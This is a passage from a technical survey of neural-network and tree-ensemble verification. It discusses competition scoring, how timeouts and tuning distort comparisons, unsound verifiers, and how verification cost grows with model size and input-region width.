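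Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for the July 2026 edition. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the input region, and the organisers evaluate it with one fixed version of the software that runs the network. If the output breaks the property exactly, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, and any tool that claimed a proof is penalised. If the output only comes within $10^{-4}$ of breaking the property, the submitting tool still gets its points, but tools that claimed a proof are no longer penalised. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the fixed software also rounds and can give the wrong result for an input very close to the boundary.

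The 2026 edition also introduced a new version of VNN-LIB, the language for writing benchmark properties. The old version had no exact grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and these parsers accepted slightly different files. The new version comes with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. The organisers published their evaluation platform so teams can rehearse on their own servers. The choice of machines, the points and the absence of a speed bonus did not change.

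### What a timeout does to an average

On the forest of 75 trees, VoTE left 84 images unsolved and Silva left 91. At 60 seconds each, these account for 5,040 of VoTE's 7,860 seconds and 5,460 of Silva's 9,710. On the images each tool solved, VoTE took about 2,820 seconds and Silva about 4,250, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the totals. An unsolved image adds 60 seconds to the total however much longer the search would have taken, so the totals become closer as more images time out.

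Leaving out the unsolved queries is worse. For example, on ten queries with a 100-second timeout, tool A might solve five in 1 second each and time out on the rest, while tool B solves the same five in 2 seconds each and the other five in 60 seconds each.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries solved | 5 | 10 |
| Average over solved queries | 1 s | 31 s |
| Average with each timeout counted as 100 s | 50.5 s | 31 s |
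| Average with each timeout counted as 1,000 s | 500.5 s | 31 s |

A looks 31 times faster than B when the average covers only solved queries, because the hard queries raise the average only for the tool that solved them. B has the lower average when each timeout counts as the full 100 seconds. Some experimenters use a penalised average, which counts a timeout as two or ten times the limit because the true time is longer. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, and a large one makes the average mostly a measure of how many queries a tool failed to solve.

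The timeout can change how verifiers rank. With a limit of 50 seconds, B also solves only five queries, and A ranks first with an average of 25.5 seconds to B's 26.

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports the same effect in a large comparison of eight complete verifiers on 79 networks, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The comparison used 100 images per network and a one-hour timeout per query. On the MNIST networks with ReLUs, Neurify averaged 1,964 seconds and VeriNet 263. These averages cover every query that at least one of the five processor-based tools solved, and count each failure as 3,600 seconds. Without the failures, Neurify averaged roughly 7 seconds per solved query and VeriNet 52.

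Neurify therefore looks seven times slower by one average and seven times faster by the other. Neither average is a good summary, because most of Neurify's failures came from an incompatible input format rather than from search. Neurify accepts images as arrays with two or four dimensions, and most of the networks it failed on take arrays with three. The average that makes Neurify look slower counts each of these failed queries as an hour of computing.

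### Which queries does each tool solve?

A cactus plot shows which tool has solved more queries at any timeout, without requiring the experimenter to choose a penalty. For each tool, the experimenter sorts the solved queries from fastest to slowest and plots the number solved against the time limit. In the example with ten queries, A's curve reaches five after 1 second and stays there. B's curve reaches five after 2 seconds, stays level with A's until 60 seconds, and then rises to ten.

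The competition reports contain such plots, but they don't show which queries each tool solved. If two tools each solve 50 queries out of 100 in similar times, their curves look similar whether they solved the same 50 or each solved the 50 that the other didn't. In the second case, a user with both tools could solve all 100.

König measures this with two statistics. Let $s(V)$ be the number of queries that at least one tool in the set $V$ solves. The marginal contribution of a tool $v$ is the number of queries that would go unsolved without it:

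$$MC_v = s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\}).$$

Suppose tools A and B both solve queries 1 to 6, and tool C solves queries 7 and 8. Removing only A or only B loses no queries, because the other tool solves the same ones, while removing C loses two. The marginal contributions of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 2. By this measure only C appears useful, even though removing both A and B would lose six queries.

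The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, corrects for this. It imagines the tools joining the set one after another, counts how many new queries each tool adds when it joins, and averages over all possible orders. With $n$ tools there are $n!$ orders, and

$$\phi_v = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \Big( s(V^{\pi}_v) - s(V^{\pi}_v \setminus \{v\}) \Big),$$

where $V^{\pi}_v$ contains $v$ and the tools that joined before it in order $\pi$. Tool A adds six queries if it joins before B and none if it joins after, so its value is 3. B also gets 3, and C gets 2. For solved queries there is a shortcut, since each query is worth one point and the tools that solve it share the point equally. The values therefore always add up to the number of queries that the tools solve together.

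König's results for the five processor-based verifiers on the 2,500 MNIST queries with ReLUs show how far the statistics can diverge:

| Verifier | Solved | Average time (s) | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 | 16 | 618 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 | 18 | 600 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 | 20 | 312 |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 | 26 | 265 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 3,241 | 23 | 118 |

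VeriNet solved the most queries but has the smallest marginal contribution. BaBSB, an implementation of the branch-and-bound method of Bunel and colleagues, solved a fifth as many, but these included 23 that no other tool solved. The number of queries solved is the more useful measure for someone who can install only one verifier, while marginal contribution matters more to someone who already has the other four. Marginal contribution also changes whenever a tool is added to the comparison or removed from it.

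Running two different verifiers can use processor time better than running one of them for longer. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, Neurify solved 915 queries and VeriNet solved 841 when each had an hour per query. When each had half an hour per query, the two together solved 963 for the same total CPU time.

### Processor time, elapsed time and GPUs

A CPU verifier can handle one query per core, so a 32-core machine can work on 32 queries at once. A GPU verifier typically uses the whole GPU for a single query. König considers an unbiased comparison of the two kinds so difficult that the thesis analyses them separately as well as together.

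Suppose a GPU tool takes 10 seconds per query and a processor-based tool takes 200 seconds on one core. The GPU tool is 20 times faster on a single query. For 320 queries, however, it takes 3,200 seconds, while a 32-core machine running the processor-based tool on one query per core takes 2,000 seconds (ten rounds of 32 queries), if the cores do not slow one another down. Which tool is cheaper then depends on the rent of each machine. VNN-COMP removes differences in rent by offering machines of equal cost, but it runs each tool on one query at a time, which suits tools that can use the whole machine for a single query. The organisers' ideas for future editions include a mode for processing queries in batches.

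SV-COMP, the competition for ordinary software verifiers, limits CPU time, whereas VNN-COMP limits elapsed time. Beyer and Strejček report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that each run gets 15 GB of memory and 15 minutes of CPU time on four processing units. A verifier that keeps all four busy uses up its CPU time in 3 minutes and 45 seconds, so parallel search does not let it do more work. In VNN-COMP, a tool with 64 virtual processors can use about two hours of processor time on an ACAS Xu query in the 116 seconds allowed. A study of parallel verification needs both elapsed time, the right measure for someone waiting for an answer, and CPU time, the right measure for someone paying for the computation, because a speed-up in elapsed time can hide a lot of extra work.

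SV-COMP enforces its limits with BenchExec, a program that runs other programs and measures the resources they use. BenchExec relies on control groups, a Linux feature that adds up the CPU time and memory of a program and all the processes it starts. Many verifiers start helper processes, but GNU time reports only the peak memory of the largest single process. A verifier with eight helpers of 1 GB each would therefore appear to need about 1 GB instead of 8 GB. For a tool that runs as one process, BenchExec and GNU time should agree closely.

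Even a reliable measurement depends on what else the machine is running. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoTE on 32 cores, slightly more images timed out, which they attributed to interference between the cores.

### Tuned tools and default settings

Most verifiers have dozens of settings, such as how to choose the next split and when to switch to a slower, tighter bound. VNN-COMP participants see the benchmarks beforehand and choose settings for each, but must do so before the organisers release the final test queries. NNV's developers, for instance, report choosing different approaches for different benchmarks.

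Suppose two benchmarks have 100 queries each. With one setting, tool A solves 90 queries of the first benchmark and 40 of the second. With another setting, it solves 40 and 90. Tool B has no settings and solves 75 of each. If A's developers tune it for each benchmark, A solves 180 queries in total and B solves 150. If a user runs A with either setting throughout, A solves 130, fewer than B.

König ran every tool with its default settings, as a user might. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, the GPU verifier BaDNB solved 2,332 of 2,500 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. α,β-CROWN has since won the 2025 and 2026 contests. These findings are compatible because the networks and tool versions differ and BaDNB did not enter those contests. But contest results show how well a tool performs when its developers tune it, and a user with an unfamiliar network may get much worse results. The organisers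 of both contests list less tuning among their future aims.

### Fast but wrong

Any comparison of verifiers' time and memory use also needs to check their answers, because none of the statistics above would expose a verifier that declared every property proved. Such a verifier would finish immediately and use almost no memory, so it would have the best average time and the best cactus plot. Its marginal contribution would also be high, because it alone would "prove" the hardest queries.

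The results for SobolBox, an unsound sampling tool, depend heavily on that check. In 2025, without the tolerance, the competition credited it with 1,122 proofs, the third-highest number among seven tools, and counted 55 of its answers as wrong. With the tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the proofs fell to 740 and the wrong answers rose to 437. Some of the reclassified properties may hold by a tiny margin, but the tool had not proved any of them.

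The competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points. *SoundnessBench* (2024) partly addresses this problem with queries whose counterexamples are known in advance, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of them must be faulty. It includes 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else, so that a quick search for counterexamples finds nothing and the verifier has to attempt a proof. The networks contain 206 of these hidden counterexamples.

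The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team later submitted the benchmark to the 2026 competition. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, because a verifier may have bugs that affect only other kinds of network or property.

In the regular part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT, which still finished fourth. Agate, an unfinished tool in its first contest, had 955 and scored zero. These counts include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample.

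The software contest, SV-COMP, has a stricter safeguard. It deducts 32 points for a wrong proof and awards 2 for a correct one, and in many categories it awards them only if a separate program confirms the verifier's evidence. In 2026 Beyer and Strejček cut the time allowed for checking a proof from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage evidence that is much easier to check than the original task is to solve. VNN-COMP's organisers name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Recording them would make verification take more time and memory.

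## How does verification time grow with model size?

An experimenter can measure how verification time grows with model size by training models that differ only in size on the same data and running the same verifier on each. This is easy with tree ensembles, because the number of trees and their depth are settings in the training software. Neural networks differ in so many ways that no single number describes their size. The most familiar measure, the number of parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts), is a poor predictor of verification time.

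### More trees, deeper trees

Each extra level of depth doubles the number of paths through a full tree, and *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) gives this as a reason to expect longer running times. In its experiments, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula of logic and arithmetic can be true, tended to take longer as the number of trees grew. The number of combinations of leaves, one from each tree, grows much faster than the number of paths. In an ensemble of 25 trees of depth 5, one more tree multiplies the combinations by 32, and one more level in every tree multiplies them by $2^{25}$, or about 33 million.

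Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how much of this growth occurs in practice. They trained random forests of 5, 11, 25, 56 and 125 trees, with depths of 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Their six datasets ranged from 178 wine samples to large collections on incomes, malware and card fraud, which they cut to 10,000 rows each. They verified the forests with the method of Kantchelian and colleagues, which turns a query into a linear program where some variables may only be 0 or 1. They solved these programs with SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core, with a limit of 12 hours per run.

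Verification time rose steeply with both depth and the number of trees. Gerlach and colleagues describe the growth as exponential or else a large polynomial, which they read off plots with a logarithmic time axis. They did not fit a curve, and with five sizes in each direction the two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart by eye. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to extrapolate. Suppose a forest of 56 trees takes 10 seconds and one of 125 trees takes 100 seconds:

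| Trees | Time, if it grows as a power of the number of trees | Time, if it grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 10 s | 10 s |
| 125 | 100 s | 100 s |
| 250 | 12 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 800 | 5.7 hours | 19,000 years |

The study's figures are consistent with either polynomial or exponential growth. On the datasets that were hard to verify, using a tenth as many trees reduced verification time by a factor of between 10 and more than 1,000. If time grows as a power of the number of trees, the exponent is between 1 and a little over 3. But a 1,000-fold difference between 12 and 125 trees is also consistent with time doubling for about every 11 trees added. The paper's conclusion describes the growth as exponential, but the plots can't establish that.

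Growth rates also vary widely between datasets. In the VoTE measurements on MNIST, increasing the number of trees from 25 to 50 in a forest of depth 5 multiplied the verification time by about 400, far more than the factor of 8 that cubic growth would give.

Gerlach and colleagues also varied the input region. For each forest, their program searched for the margin at which an attacker could overturn about a tenth of the correct predictions, and their reported times are totals for all rounds of that search. On the larger datasets, deeper forests had smaller margins. Smaller regions are usually easier to verify, so at a fixed margin, verification time may grow more steeply with depth than it does in their plots.

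### Boosted trees and random forests

In a second experiment, Gerlach and colleagues tuned eight training methods on each dataset and verified the resulting models. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. Verifying gradient boosting machines took about a tenth as long as verifying random forests.

The models in this comparison differ in size because the number and depth of trees were tuned separately for each method. Gerlach and colleagues believe that size alone cannot explain the gap, but say they don't know how much it contributes. The boosted models were also less accurate. On Ionosphere, a set of 351 radar readings, they classified 85 percent of the test cases correctly, compared with 92 percent for the random forests.

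The gap is even wider in the VoTE measurements on MNIST, which compare the two types at equal size. With 50 trees of depth 10, verifying the forest took roughly 2,000 times as long as verifying the gradient boosting machine. With 50 trees of depth 5, the older tool that listed every reachable combination of leaves took about 170 times as long on the forest as on the boosted ensemble, so the boosted ensemble probably had far fewer reachable combinations. All these figures come from one dataset, and nobody has shown that the same holds for boosted trees in general.

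Verification can also take much longer than training. Groot, a method that trains forests to resist small changes to the input, trained in about 3 seconds or less on each of the six datasets, but its forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Treant, another such method, took 48 minutes to train on Ionosphere, but verification was up to 1,000 times faster. Tuning a model for robustness requires verifying every candidate, so a method that trains quickly can still be slow overall.

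### Ensembles of 800 trees

The tool in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) handles ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. Such an ensemble has up to $2^{6400}$ combinations of leaves, a number with more than 1,900 digits. The tool checks feature sensitivity, meaning whether changing only certain inputs can change the prediction, rather than robustness around a data point. For example, a bank might want to know whether its model could ever reverse a loan decision when only the applicant's sex changes.

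Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, define the property for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that agree on everything outside a chosen set of features. The ensemble is sensitive to that set if some such pair satisfies

$$\sigma(f(x)) \ge 0.5 + p \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(f(x')) \le 0.5 - p,$$

where $f$ is the sum of the trees' outputs, $\sigma$ turns this sum into a probability, and $p$ sets how confident both predictions must be. In their example, two trees recommend television programmes from three inputs. Changing the third input of (6, 2, 14) to 17 moves the sum from −1.1 to 0.7, and the probability from 0.25 to 0.67. Changing the first input of (6, 4, 14) to 8 moves the sum from 10.1 to −9.9, from near certainty to near certainty of the opposite. With $p = 0.4$, only the second pair counts.

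A sensitivity query covers the whole input space, whereas a robustness query covers a small box where many leaves are unreachable. For a sensitivity query, the verifier must also follow two inputs through the trees at once. Ahmad and colleagues prove the problem NP-hard even for a single feature and trees of depth 3, and Varshney and colleagues extend the result to trees of depth 1, which have only one test each. These results concern worst-case ensembles, so they do not conflict with the 800-tree experiments, which used trained ones. The search can stop as soon as it finds one sensitive pair, so sensitive ensembles may take much less time than others.

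Varshney and colleagues also require the pair to lie close to the training data. Without this condition, a solver may return a pair of inputs that no real applicant could resemble, and a bank would learn little from it.

Counting all the sensitive regions is harder than finding one, because the search cannot stop at the first. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik and Garg (2026) split the count into subproblems and store each as a decision diagram, a compact graph of a function's values. They report that their tool, XCount, is much faster than general counting programs and scales well with the number and depth of trees.

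Some models have few enough features that a general-purpose solver can check them over their whole domain. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) used the SMT solver Z3 to check boosted trees that predict from four features whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. One requirement was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk, which the solver checks by comparing two inputs that differ in a single feature. The most accurate boosted model, with 82.5 percent accuracy, violated this requirement and three others.

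### Parameters and solved queries in VNN-COMP

For neural networks, the widest range of sizes comes from the annual competition. The networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025 range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The following table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved on eight of the benchmarks, either with a proof or with a counterexample:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved | Unsolved |
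|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 | 25 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 0 |
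| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not predict whether the tool can solve a query. The tool solved every query on VGG-16, the largest network, but left more than a third unsolved on vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller.

The benchmark designers' choice of queries partly explains this. For the vision transformers, they removed every query that simple bound propagation could prove and every query for which a quick attack found a counterexample. The 75 unsolved transformer queries are therefore out of 200 hard ones, and the unsolved share over all images would be smaller. The designers filtered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet queries in a similar way, but kept some with counterexamples. On VGG-16, by contrast, some queries let only one pixel change.

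VGG-16 also shows why parameters are the wrong thing to count. Its first layer slides 64 filters over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours and uses the same weights at every position, so the layer has only 1,792 parameters. But it applies a ReLU to each filter's output at each position, for a total of 3.2 million ReLUs. A fully connected layer near the end of the network links 25,088 values to 4,096 neurons. It has 103 million parameters, three quarters of the total, but only about 0.03% of the network's ReLUs.

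If a query lets one pixel change, it affects only the patches that contain that pixel, of which there are at most nine. At most 576 of the 3.2 million ReLUs in the first layer can therefore change value. The others have the same input throughout the region, so the verifier can replace each with a constant. The change can reach more ReLUs in later layers, but the verifier still starts with a far smaller problem than one would expect from the parameter count.

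### Unstable neurons

Only unstable neurons require a verifier to check two cases, so their number is a more natural measure of difficulty than the number of parameters or the total number of neurons. Estimating it also takes little compute, since one pass of bound propagation identifies the neurons that might change sign.

A small construction separates the effect of unstable neurons from the effect of what the network computes. Suppose a neuron's sum $z$ lies between 2 and 6 in the region. The neuron is stable and outputs $z$. Now replace it with two neurons and a constant:

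$$z = \max(0, z - 4) - \max(0, 4 - z) + 4.$$

The network still computes the same function, but both new neurons are unstable. A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately no longer has an exact linear expression for $z$ and may have to split on the new neurons to recover one.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a tool, Relusplitter, that makes a network's properties harder to verify by making stable neurons unstable without changing the network's function. The 2025 competition included a benchmark of about 220 queries on a mixture of rewritten and original networks, some of them from ACAS Xu. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 171 of these queries, while nnenum solved 24, after solving all 186 in the regular ACAS Xu benchmark. Unstable neurons alone don't explain nnenum's drop, because some of the other networks were larger than those of ACAS Xu and the timeouts differed.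 But comparing a rewritten network with its original isolates the effect of unstable neurons well, because both give the same output for every input.

The number of unstable neurons is still only a rough predictor of verification time. It limits the number of possible sign patterns, but a good bound may prove the property before the verifier splits on any neuron, and fixing a few neurons often settles many others, as on ACAS Xu. The count also depends on the verifier, since loose bounds make some stable neurons look unstable. It depends on the input region as much as on the network, so a network has no single count.

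### Transformers and language

The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't reflect much of the difficulty of verifying a transformer. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as image patches or words, and an operation called attention determines how strongly each piece influences the others. Attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, and uses exponentials.

One split makes a ReLU linear on each side, but no number of splits makes a product $ab$ linear. When $a$ and $b$ are both between −1 and 1, the best piecewise-linear upper bound exceeds the true product by up to 1. Halving the range of $a$ reduces this maximum excess to 1/2, and halving the range again reduces it to 1/4. The bounds keep improving but never become exact, so the verifier has to keep splitting until they are tight enough to verify the property.

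The vision transformers in the 2025 competition are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They classify about 60 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. For each query, the verifiers had to prove that changing each colour value by up to 1/255 cannot alter the predicted class. Within 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved this for 125 of the 200 queries, PyRAT for 83 and NeuralSAT for 67. None found a counterexample.

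Transformers are easier to verify when few inputs can vary. The image generators in the competition, some of which contain a vision transformer, take a distance and four random numbers and produce a camera picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as a single network and must prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. Only the five input numbers can vary, even though the picture has thousands of pixels, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved all 21 queries.

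The competition's sentence benchmark can use networks of only 4,000 parameters because it leaves the language model out of the proof. Its designers took sentences such as questions to a medical chatbot and reworded each one in several ways. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and the smallest box around these lists became the input region. The verifier then proves that a classifier with 128 ReLUs gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover rewordings outside the box.

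### Training networks to be easier to verify

Training can reduce the number of unstable neurons. Calzavara and colleagues credit the idea of designing training and verification together to Xiao and colleagues, who in 2018 proposed training networks for ReLU stability. If a neuron's sum lies between $l$ and $h$ in the region around a training example, the product $l \cdot h$ is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. Ordinary training minimises a penalty for wrong predictions. Adding a penalty for negative products pushes the sums away from zero, so the trained network has fewer unstable neurons.

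The two penalties conflict because a network with no unstable neurons would be linear around each training example, and a network that is close to linear over large regions may fit the data less well. Whoever trains the network has to choose how much weight to give the second penalty.

Training with interval bound propagation applies to the network's output rather than to single neurons. For each training example, the program computes limits on the output over a whole box of inputs and penalises the network if those limits allow a wrong class. The network therefore learns weights for which limits that take little compute are already tight. One benchmark of the 2025 competition uses networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, trained in three ways: normally, with interval bounds, and with a related method that passes more precise sets through the network. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 131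 counterexamples and 22 proofs and left 27 queries unsolved. These totals combine the three training methods, so they don't measure how much each one helped.

### Tree ensembles with thresholds far apart

For trees, a change in training can do more than reduce the number of cases. It can remove the exponential growth altogether, at least for robustness over a box. Calzavara and colleagues achieve this with large-spread ensembles. Take all the thresholds that different trees apply to the same input, and let the spread $\psi$ be the smallest distance between any two of them. If an attacker can change each input by at most $k$, the condition is

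$$\psi > 2k.$$

Suppose $k = 1$, one tree tests whether $x_1 \le 10$, and another tests whether $x_1 \le 13$. The attacker can move $x_1$ only within an interval of width 2, which cannot contain both thresholds, so for any given input the attacker can change the path through at most one of the trees. If the second threshold were 11 and $x_1$ were 10.5, the attacker could cross either threshold. Moving $x_1$ down to reach a harmful leaf in the first tree might then rule out a harmful leaf in the second. Ordinary ensembles are hard to verify because of such interactions, which require a verifier to examine the trees together.

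Without interactions, every combination of leaves that the attacker can reach separately is also reachable jointly. The smallest output over the region $R$ is then simply a sum,

$$\min_{x' \in R} \sum_i t_i(x') = \sum_i \min_{x' \in R} t_i(x').$$

For an ordinary ensemble, the right-hand side is only a lower limit, and VoTE would have to split the region whenever that limit was too low. For a large-spread ensemble, the right-hand side is exact, so the verifier only has to go through each tree once, pick the worst leaf within reach, and add up the values. The time is proportional to the total number of nodes, so doubling the number of trees of the same size doubles the time.

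The result depends on how the attacker's limit is defined. A box, or $L_\infty$ limit, restricts the change to each input separately. An $L_1$ limit restricts the total size of the changes, so the attacker must choose which trees to target. Reaching a harmful leaf requires a certain change to the input and has a certain effect on the output. Choosing the best set of leaves within the limit is a version of the knapsack problem, and Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification remains NP-hard for $L_1$, $L_2$ and every other $L_p$ norm with finite $p$.

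It is also NP-hard for the $L_0$ norm, which limits how many inputs may change but not by how much. In that case the standard table method for knapsack problems takes time proportional to

$$m \cdot k \cdot 2^D$$

for $m$ trees of depth at most $D$ and $k$ changeable inputs. This is fast when $k$ is small, as it usually is. However, the spread condition becomes much stricter, because an attacker who can change an input by any amount can cross all its thresholds. The condition then holds only if no two trees test the same input.

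To train such ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a common library for gradient boosting. Once a tree uses a threshold for an input, the program prevents later trees from using nearby thresholds for that input. If an input ranges from 0 to 1 and $k$ is 0.03, thresholds from different trees must be more than 0.06 apart, so at most 17 trees can test that input. This leaves plenty of room with 784 pixels, but with ten inputs, or a larger margin, the program could run out of permitted thresholds and stop adding trees.

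The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. On three two-class tasks (telling the digit 2 from 6, T-shirts from dresses, and spam web pages from others), the restricted ensembles were as accurate as ordinary ones to two decimal places when the attacker was limited to a box. For the $L_0$ and $L_1$ norms, the largest loss was 3 percentage points, from 99 to 96 percent on the spam pages. An earlier version, for forests in which each tree casts one vote, reached only 85 percent on the spam pages, compared with 97 percent for the boosted version at the same margin. These are easy tasks with small margins, and the loss could be greater elsewhere.

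Calzavara and colleagues then verified 500 test inputs per task with their own tool, CARVE-GBM, and compared it with Silva on ordinary boosted ensembles of the same size. At the largest margins, Silva took 3,448 seconds on the clothing images and 2,142 on the spam pages, while CARVE-GBM took 4 seconds on each. On the digits, however, both tools took 3 seconds at the largest margin, and at the smallest Silva took 1 second and CARVE-GBM took 13. The team has no clear explanation, except that some instances of an NP-hard problem are easy.

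CARVE-GBM's speed advantage grew with ensemble size. On the clothing images, with at most 32 leaves per tree, it was roughly 10 times faster than its competitors for the smallest ensembles and more than 400 times faster for the largest, which had 125 trees. The true ratio may be higher, because the competitors stopped after 30 seconds on each input. The method can speed up the verification of an existing ensemble only if its thresholds happen to satisfy the condition. Otherwise, the owner would have to train a new one.

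## How does the size of the input region affect the cost?

The same model can take milliseconds to verify over one region and hours over another. The total time depends on how many inputs may vary, how far each may vary, and how many regions the verifier has to check. Each region needs its own query, so ten thousand test images require ten thousand queries, and their times add up. The number of varying inputs and the width of their ranges change the difficulty of each query, sometimes exponentially.

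### Width and a single neuron

A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Let $z_0$ be its value at the centre of the box. If each input can move by at most $\epsilon$, the sum rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by $\epsilon$ and every input with a negative weight goes down by $\epsilon$. The sum therefore spans

$$z_0 - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; z \;\le\; z_0 + \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

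and the neuron is unstable when $|z_0| < \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

Suppose a neuron has five inputs with weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. The absolute weights add up to 1.5, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the weighted sum can move by 0.015 either way. The neuron stays active throughout the box if $z_0 = 0.1$ but is unstable if $z_0 = 0.01$.

With 784 inputs and the same average weight of 0.3, the sum could move by 2.35. But networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights, because training software commonly starts them at a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs. This scaling would reduce the average weight to about 0.024 and the movement to 0.188, which is still 12.5 times the movement with five inputs.

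Suppose a layer has 300 neurons whose values at the centre of the input region are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A movement of 0.015 in these values makes four or five neurons unstable, and a movement of 0.188 makes 56 unstable. Until no stable neurons are left, doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the number of unstable neurons and therefore squares the largest possible number of sign patterns.

If only one of the 784 inputs may vary, only that input's weight affects how much the sum changes, which is about 0.00024. The input would have to vary by 7.84 instead of 0.01 to make the same 56 neurons unstable. Even then, the query would be far easier. Each first-layer neuron changes sign at most once as the input varies, so 56 neurons divide its range into at most 57 pieces. When all 784 inputs vary, 56 neurons can have $2^{56}$ sign patterns, about $7 \times 10^{16}$.

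One competition benchmark varies both the number of inputs that change and how far they change. Its networks, supplied by Collins Aerospace, use several hundred sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. According to Kaulen and colleagues, 2 to 16 readings vary by 5 to 40 percent in the benchmark's robustness queries. If all the weights and readings were of equal size, varying 16 readings by 40 percent would move a first-layer sum 64 times as far as varying 2 readings by 5 percent.

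A wider box also loosens the bounds in later layers. Interval arithmetic applies the same formula to the ranges of the previous layer, as if those values could vary independently. If each neuron's absolute weights add up to 5, the computed range can grow fivefold per layer, or 15,625-fold over six layers, although the true range is usually much narrower. Straight-line bounds also loosen. For a ReLU whose input lies between $-r$ and $r$, the line joining the end points is up to $r/2$ too high.

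*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) measured verification time on MNIST networks as the perturbation size tripled from 0.005 to 0.015. On a medium-sized network, one method's time rose from 302 to 3,148 seconds and another's from 103 to 2,462. On a larger network, one method ran out of memory at 0.01, and the other's time rose from 123 seconds at 0.005 to 1,523 at 0.015.

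### Thresholds inside the box

In a tree ensemble, only the thresholds inside the box matter. Widening the box therefore adds no new cases until it reaches another threshold.

The earlier example had 25 trees of depth 5 with 775 tests. If the trees have five inputs between 0 and 1, each with 155 evenly spaced thresholds, a box with $\epsilon = 0.05$ covers a tenth of each input's range and contains about 15 thresholds per input. These thresholds divide the box into $16^5$ cells, about a million, compared with $9 \times 10^{10}$ for the whole domain. Halving $\epsilon$ leaves about seven thresholds per input and $8^5$ cells, which is 32 times fewer.

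With 784 inputs, nearly every test could use a different pixel. A box that covers a tenth of each pixel's range would then contain about 77 thresholds, and each could double the number of cells, for a total of $2^{77}$, or $1.5 \times 10^{23}$. Halving $\epsilon$ would reduce this to about $2^{38}$. The number of cells grows as a power of the box's width when there are few inputs, but it can grow exponentially when there are many.

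But a margin of one grey level either way covers less than one percent of a pixel's range. On the same assumptions, it contains about six thresholds, which divide it into 64 cells. This helps explain how VoTE could check 10,500 images on a forest of this size in 3 seconds. The estimate is rough because training places thresholds where the data are dense, and the test images lie there too.

### Cutting a region into smaller boxes

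Since smaller boxes are easier, a verifier can cut a large region up and check the parts. Cutting the range of each of $d$ inputs into $k$ parts gives $k^d$ boxes:

| Varying inputs | Boxes with 2 parts per input | Boxes with 10 parts per input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 million |
| 25 | 34 million | $10^{25}$ |
| 784 | $10^{236}$ | $10^{784}$ |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much easier each box becomes. In a network with one hidden layer, halving every input range roughly halves the number of unstable neurons, from $u$ to $u/2$. Each box then has up to $2^{u/2}$ sign patterns, and there are $2^d$ boxes, so the total is

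$$2^{\,d + u/2},$$

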